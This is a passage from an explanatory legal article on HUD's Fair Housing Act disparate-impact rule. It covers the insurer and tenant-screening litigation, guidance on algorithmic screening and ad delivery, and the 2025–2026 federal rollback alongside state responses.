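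HUD said the ordinary three-step test was the right framework for claims involving algorithms, artificial intelligence and machine learning, and it wrote no special provisions for algorithms. One commenter asked for separate guidance on these technologies, and HUD said it would consider the request because the field was changing quickly.

HUD also dropped the 2020 rule's defense for policies reasonably necessary to comply with a third party's requirements. This mattered to mortgage lenders that follow the standards of Fannie Mae or federal agencies. HUD responded that such a lender could still argue that federal guidelines caused the disparity, or that its practice was necessary to comply with them. But if a lender could comply in two ways and chose the more discriminatory one, HUD thought the lender should be held responsible for that choice. This is better than a blanket defense, although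 a lender may have to litigate to find out whether it had a choice.

### Objections from lenders, landlords and insurers

Business commenters told HUD that the restored test was vague and would expose them to expensive lawsuits. Some credit unions wanted a safe harbor because the law limits whom they may accept as members, and because even getting a weak case dismissed costs a small institution money. Other commenters proposed protecting companies that follow written policies with nondiscriminatory goals. HUD refused all these requests, saying it had no authority to create exemptions that are not in the Act. It also said that in its experience the 2013 rule had not increased litigation, but it gave no figures.

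One commenter raised a more specific concern, citing a landlord the commenter had represented. The landlord had bought a building, planned costly improvements, and decided to raise rents and stop accepting housing vouchers, which are government subsidies that pay part of a tenant's rent. Tenants sued over the effect on Black, Hispanic and disabled residents. Their claim survived summary judgment because they might have been able to show a less discriminatory alternative, such as raising rents less or making fewer improvements, which shows how open-ended the third step can be. HUD replied that such claims may succeed or fail on their facts, and that courts would apply the same test even without its rule.

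The American Bankers Association and its allies argued in court that the 2023 rule conflicts with the Fair Housing Act and with *Inclusive Communities*, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files coalition amicus brief urging Seventh Circuit to vacate HUD’s 2023* (2024).

Insurers had the most to gain from an outcome-prediction defense. An insurer bases premiums on expected losses, so it could answer a disparate-impact claim by showing that its predictions matched its customers' actual losses for each group. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC, 2023) said that without relief from the rule, insurers would be less able to evaluate risk accurately and homeowners would pay more. The three-step test does not forbid accurate risk factors, but insurers' main difficulty is that they cannot know in advance which factors will survive it.

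They also objected that states already regulate insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override state insurance law unless the statute specifically concerns insurance. HUD replied that its rule did not change how the Fair Housing Act relates to state insurance law.

NAMIC and another trade group, the American Insurance Association, had been challenging the rule in federal court in Washington, D.C., since 2013. Judge Richard Leon struck it down in 2014 because he found that the Act did not allow disparate-impact claims at all, but the Supreme Court held the next year in *Inclusive Communities* that it did. The trade groups then amended their complaint to argue that the rule went beyond what the Supreme Court had allowed. WBK's *Litigation Developments* explains that they objected to applying the rule to underwriting and rating, which is how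 insurers decide whom to cover and what to charge.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023), NAMIC was pursuing the case alone by the end. Judge Leon granted HUD summary judgment on September 19, 2023. Orrick's *Challenge to HUD fair housing rule denied* (2023) reports that he held that the rule does not exceed the limits on disparate-impact liability. In March 2024, Judge Pallmeyer also granted HUD summary judgment in a separate insurers' suit in Illinois, *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al* (2024), and the insurers appealed.

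### Can a plaintiff sue the vendor?

HUD had justified the second branch of the model defense, which covered models supplied by third parties, partly by assuming that plaintiffs could sue the vendor. Two tenant-screening cases tested that assumption. The defendant in both was the same company, named CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions in the first case and, after a name change, SafeRent Solutions in the second.

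*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* began when Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment in 2016. The property manager refused after CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software reported a disqualifying criminal record. The record was a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction, but the software did not show the details to the staff handling the application. In 2019, Judge Vanessa Bryant let the Fair Housing Act claims against CoreLogic proceed. After a trial, she ruled for the company on those claims in July 2023, finding that the landlord had chosen which kinds of records CrimSAFE would flag and had made the decision about the apartment. Arroyo won a small award under a separate credit-reporting law, and the plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit.

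Less than a week after Bryant's decision, Judge Angel Kelley in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the Fair Housing Act claims in *Louis v. SafeRent*. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, had been refused an apartment after receiving a low SafeRent score, despite a long record of paying her rent on time. She and the other plaintiffs alleged that the score relied on credit history, gave no weight to vouchers, and disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that landlords made the rental decisions. HUD and the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the Act can apply to screening companies, and Kelley agreed that it was not limited to landlords.

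Two differences between the cases help reconcile their outcomes. The landlord selected the criteria for CrimSAFE, while SafeRent itself chose the factors in its score and their weights. Bryant also ruled after hearing the evidence, while Kelley, at an earlier stage, had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true. Neither ruling bound other courts, so HUD's assumption in 2019 that a plaintiff could sue the vendor was plausible but far from settled.

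SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not provide scores for applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent organization acceptable to the plaintiffs had validated the score. HUD's 2019 proposal would also have relied on outside validation, but it would have let the defendant choose the reviewer and use the review to defeat the claim.

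### The 2024 guidance

In May 2024, HUD issued two guidance documents that applied the Act to automated systems. Guidance lacks the legal force of a regulation, but it shows companies how the agency interprets the law.

In the document on tenant screening, HUD said that both landlords and screening companies can be liable, and that a landlord who leaves the decision to a vendor is still responsible. HUD advised both to use only criteria relevant to whether someone would be a good tenant, check that records are accurate, tell rejected applicants the reasons, and let them dispute mistakes. It warned against broad exclusions based on credit, eviction or criminal history. Credit history, for example, may reveal little about whether a tenant will pay when a voucher covers much of the rent. HUD also told companies that use complex models to test them for disparities and look for less discriminatory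 alternatives.

The second document covered online advertising of housing and home loans. An advertiser can discriminate by choosing an audience that excludes a protected class. HUD warned that a platform's delivery system can produce a similar result even when the advertiser chooses a broad audience, because the system predicts who will respond to an advertisement and may show it mostly to people of one race or sex. HUD recommended that platforms handle housing advertisements through a separate process, remove targeting options that relate to protected classes, and test who actually sees the advertisements.

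## The federal retreat from disparate impact, 2025–2026

The disparate-impact claim in housing comes from the Fair Housing Act. Congress has not amended the Act on this point, and the Supreme Court has not revisited *Inclusive Communities*. HUD's regulation, 24 CFR 100.500, contains the three-step test, and HUD can change it only through a rulemaking that courts may review. HUD proposed to delete the regulation in January 2026 but had not done so by early December. HUD's enforcement policy determines which complaints the agency pursues, and HUD can change it with a memorandum, as it did in September 2025. Reports that the government has abolished disparate impact in housing tend to confuse the enforcement policy with the regulation, and both with the Act.

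### The executive order and HUD's enforcement policy

On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination whenever outcomes differ, even if everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed. He directed agencies to review their disparate-impact regulations and consider amending or repealing them. The order could not change the Fair Housing Act or stop anyone from suing under it.

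HUD started with its disparate-impact regulation, sending a final rule on August 4, 2025, to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them (Blackwell and Springer, 2025, *HUD Sends Disparate Impact Rule Changes to OMB*). HUD had not first published a proposal for public comment. In a letter on September 9, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups objected that HUD was violating the Administrative Procedure Act (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2025, *Coalition letter to HUD and OMB opposing weakening of disparate impact rule*, posted by the National Consumer Law Center). The signers had not seen the rule's text but noted that its title was the same as the 2020 rule's. HUD never published that draft as a final rule, and in January 2026 it issued a proposal for public comment.

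Changing enforcement policy was quicker because agencies generally do not need public comment to set priorities or withdraw guidance. In a September 16, 2025, memorandum, HUD said it would prioritize claims of intentional discrimination over disparate-impact claims. It also revoked guidance it considered inconsistent with the Act's text, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

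These changes matter most to people who cannot afford a lawsuit and rely on HUD to investigate. A rejected tenant who suspects that a screening score was discriminatory usually has no evidence of intent and no access to the model, so a disparate-impact complaint to HUD was one of the few inexpensive ways to get the model examined.

Revoking guidance has less legal effect. If HUD's revocation covers the two 2024 documents on tenant screening and online advertising, companies no longer have a detailed account of how the agency would apply the Act to automated systems. The revocation does not give them a defense, because the documents never had the force of law.

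### The proposal to delete the regulation

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete section 100.500 and a sentence elsewhere in its rules saying that a practice's discriminatory effect can establish a violation. It proposed no replacement. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations* (2026), HUD took the position that courts should decide whether and how disparate-impact claims apply, but it did not call those claims invalid.

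HUD did not revive the model defense or the outcome-prediction defense, so deleting the disparate-impact rule would give lenders less certainty than HUD's 2019 proposal would have. HUD's regulations would no longer contain the test lenders disliked, but they would also offer no safe harbor, and the standard would depend on which court heard the case.

Some law firms reported the proposal as if it were final, including Nixon Peabody in an alert published a week later, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). HUD still called the January document a proposed rule in August. It had published no final rule by early December 2026, so the text it restored in 2023 is still in force.

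The proposal also affects the insurers' long-running case. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies had appealed its 2023 defeat to the D.C. Circuit. At the argument in November 2024, one judge attacked the association's claim that it was challenging the rule as a whole, according to Law360's *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al*. On January 31, 2025, after the change of administration, HUD asked the court to pause the appeal. The insurers did not oppose the request (Simpson Thacher, 2025).

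On December 5, 2025, HUD told the court that it intended to reconsider the rule and that its draft was still under review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD proposes to remove its Fair Housing Act disparate impact rule* (2026). In *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From 'Disparate Impact' Liability*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff expects the appeal to become moot once HUD issues a new rule. That has not happened yet. If it does, the D.C. Circuit may never decide whether the three-step test is lawful for insurance pricing, and insurers would still face private suits with that question unresolved.

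### HUD's reasons and the replies

HUD gave three main reasons for deleting the regulation: the executive order, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on agency powers, and changes in case law.

In explaining the first, HUD repeated the order's complaint about presumptions, writing that its earlier rules "imposed a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". That misdescribes the current text, which requires the plaintiff to prove that a particular practice caused the disparity. A fairer complaint is that a lender must pay to justify its model once the plaintiff has made a prima facie case, but HUD could have addressed that by moving the burden of proof without deleting the test.

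The ACLU (2026), commenting jointly with the Impact Fund, called the rule an "effective and well-established civil rights enforcement tool" against discriminatory policies that appear neutral. The National Fair Housing Alliance went further in its 2025 letter, saying the rule ensures that landlords and lenders use "the fairest policy available". That is an overstatement, because the rule does not require lenders to search for a fairer policy.

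HUD's second reason was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to find the best interpretation of an ambiguous law themselves. For the previous forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's interpretation if it was reasonable. HUD concluded that its regulation no longer carries "deferential weight" and that courts, not an agency, should interpret disparate-impact liability.

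HUD is right that a judge hearing a case against the lender with the credit-score cutoff does not have to adopt the three-step test just because HUD wrote it. But that is not a reason for HUD to have no test. In *Loper Bright*, the Court did not tell agencies to stop interpreting the laws they administer, and HUD conceded that a court is free to consider an agency's view. The decision also does little to weaken the claim that the Act allows disparate-impact liability, since the Court in *Inclusive Communities* relied on the Act's wording and history and did not defer to HUD. The real estate agents' national association, NAR (2026), told HUD that disparate-impact liability is settled law and that the agency should keep using it, particularly against discriminatory local government policies.

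In its argument from *Loper Bright*, HUD also overlooks its own investigators and administrative law judges, who follow the regulation on what each side must prove. Deleting it could revive the judges' old disagreement about who must prove whether a better alternative exists, regardless of how much deference federal courts give HUD.

HUD's third reason was that case law "continues to develop", leaving the regulation out of date. HUD did not identify anything in the current text that a court had since rejected. It could have cited the Fifth Circuit, which reads *Inclusive Communities* as requiring more of plaintiffs than HUD's rule does. But disagreement among courts seems a better reason to revise a regulation than to delete it, and HUD originally adopted a regulation because courts disagreed.

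The Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights law organization, responded by citing earlier uses of disparate impact. In 1975, an appeals court approved the use of the Act against a zoning ordinance that had an unjustified discriminatory effect on Black people. HUD recognized disparate impact in its policy documents from at least the early 1990s, and in 1994 it joined the Justice Department and nine other agencies in a policy statement that did the same. This history is a good reply to any suggestion that HUD invented the liability in 2013. It also helps HUD a little, because it shows that courts decided these cases for decades without a regulation. Without one, though, a national lender would have to plan for several legal tests at once.

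HUD allowed 30 days for comments, although its own policy calls for at least 60. It argued that deleting the regulation "does not change any requirements or affect any rights or obligations", and that it had already considered about 56,000 comments on its 2011, 2019 and 2021 proposals. Those proposals were to write, rewrite or restore the test, and none would have left HUD without one. HUD also said that removing the regulation "as expeditiously as possible" was in the public interest, but it had not issued a final rule nearly ten months after the comment period closed on February 13.

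HUD's claim that deleting the rule would change nothing is mostly true for someone who can afford to sue, because the right to sue comes from the Act. It is less convincing for someone who relies on HUD. It is also hard to reconcile with HUD's claim that deletion would help reduce regulatory burdens, because it is unclear whose burden would be lighter if no one's obligations changed. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), which civil rights, consumer and community development groups also signed, urged HUD to keep the regulation. Consumer Finance Monitor expects supporters of the rule to sue if HUD removes it.

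### The August proposal on federally funded housing

On August 10, 2026, HUD published a supplemental proposal about a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. HUD's Title VI regulations forbid recipients to use methods or choose housing sites that have a discriminatory effect. HUD proposed to remove both prohibitions, along with provisions on affirmative action and some employment practices. Comments were due on October 9.

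HUD has a stronger legal argument for deleting its Title VI disparate-impact rules than it had in January. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court described Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, whereas in *Inclusive Communities* it held that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact. But the practical effect would also be greater. Because of *Sandoval*, only the government can enforce the Title VI rules, so if HUD deletes them, no one will be able to bring a disparate-impact claim under HUD's Title VI rules.

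HUD counted 500 active and 585 closed Title VI investigations and compliance reviews from 2023 to 2025, but it does not track which concerned only disparate impact, so the number of cases the proposal would affect is hard to estimate. The proposal matters more to housing authorities and other recipients of HUD grants than to most mortgage lenders, because HUD's authority to write Title VI rules does not extend to contracts of insurance or guaranty, such as federal mortgage insurance.

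HUD was following other agencies. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July.

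### What a lender using a model still faces

The mortgage lender with the credit-score cutoff has much less to fear from federal agencies in December 2026 than it did two years earlier. HUD gives disparate-impact complaints low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed references to disparate impact from its fair-lending handbook, as ArentFox Schiff notes.

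Rejected applicants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, generally within two years. Private plaintiffs can win without HUD, as they did in *Saint-Jean v. Emigrant Mortgage*. Black homeowners in New York City had taken out refinancing loans whose interest rate rose to 18% if they missed payments. A jury found the lender liable for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on January 12, 2026, two days before HUD published its proposal.

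A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and because the jury found intentional discrimination, the verdict is weaker evidence of what a disparate-impact claim can achieve alone. The homeowners sued in 2011, so the case took almost 15 years. Few rejected applicants could sustain a lawsuit that long, particularly if they needed an expert to build and test an alternative model.

If HUD deletes its regulation, the lender's prospects will depend more on where the applicants sue. The Second Circuit has read *Inclusive Communities* as adopting HUD's approach, so courts there might still let the applicants win with the alternative rule that counts rent payments. In the Fifth Circuit, the lender could argue that it did not cause the differences in credit scores, and the case might end before anyone considered the alternative.

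The rules on credit discrimination have changed more than the housing rules. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, effective July 21, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate-impact liability.

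Mortgage lenders gain less from the Regulation B change than credit card or car lenders do, because they are subject to the Fair Housing Act as well as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB said the Fair Housing Act, unlike the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, permits claims based on effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized* therefore warned lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. The change matters for age because, of the two laws, only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it. Regulation B no longer supports a claim based solely on the effect of a proxy for age, such as the length of an applicant's credit history.

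Two lawsuits challenge the new Regulation B. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington on May 27 with three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, a company that finds and reduces bias in credit models. The plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction, and the two sides will not finish filing their arguments until January 12, 2027, according to the blog Consumer Finance Monitor. In the blog's view, the Supreme Court may eventually side with the CFPB because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the kind of wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

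State law is the other main source of risk, and HUD cannot repeal it. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on housing and lending in which they said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The guidance creates no new liability, but it is a warning to lenders in those states that they still risk public enforcement.

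New Jersey has gone further and adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). HUD made much the same argument in its August proposal, saying that disparate-impact liability encourages racial balancing. The argument is strongest when a lender sets different cutoffs for different races. It is weaker when a lender counts rent payments, because the same rule applies to everyone. But a lender that counts them because doing so narrows a racial gap has still taken race into account, so the constitutional concern that Kennedy raised in 2015 does not entirely go away.
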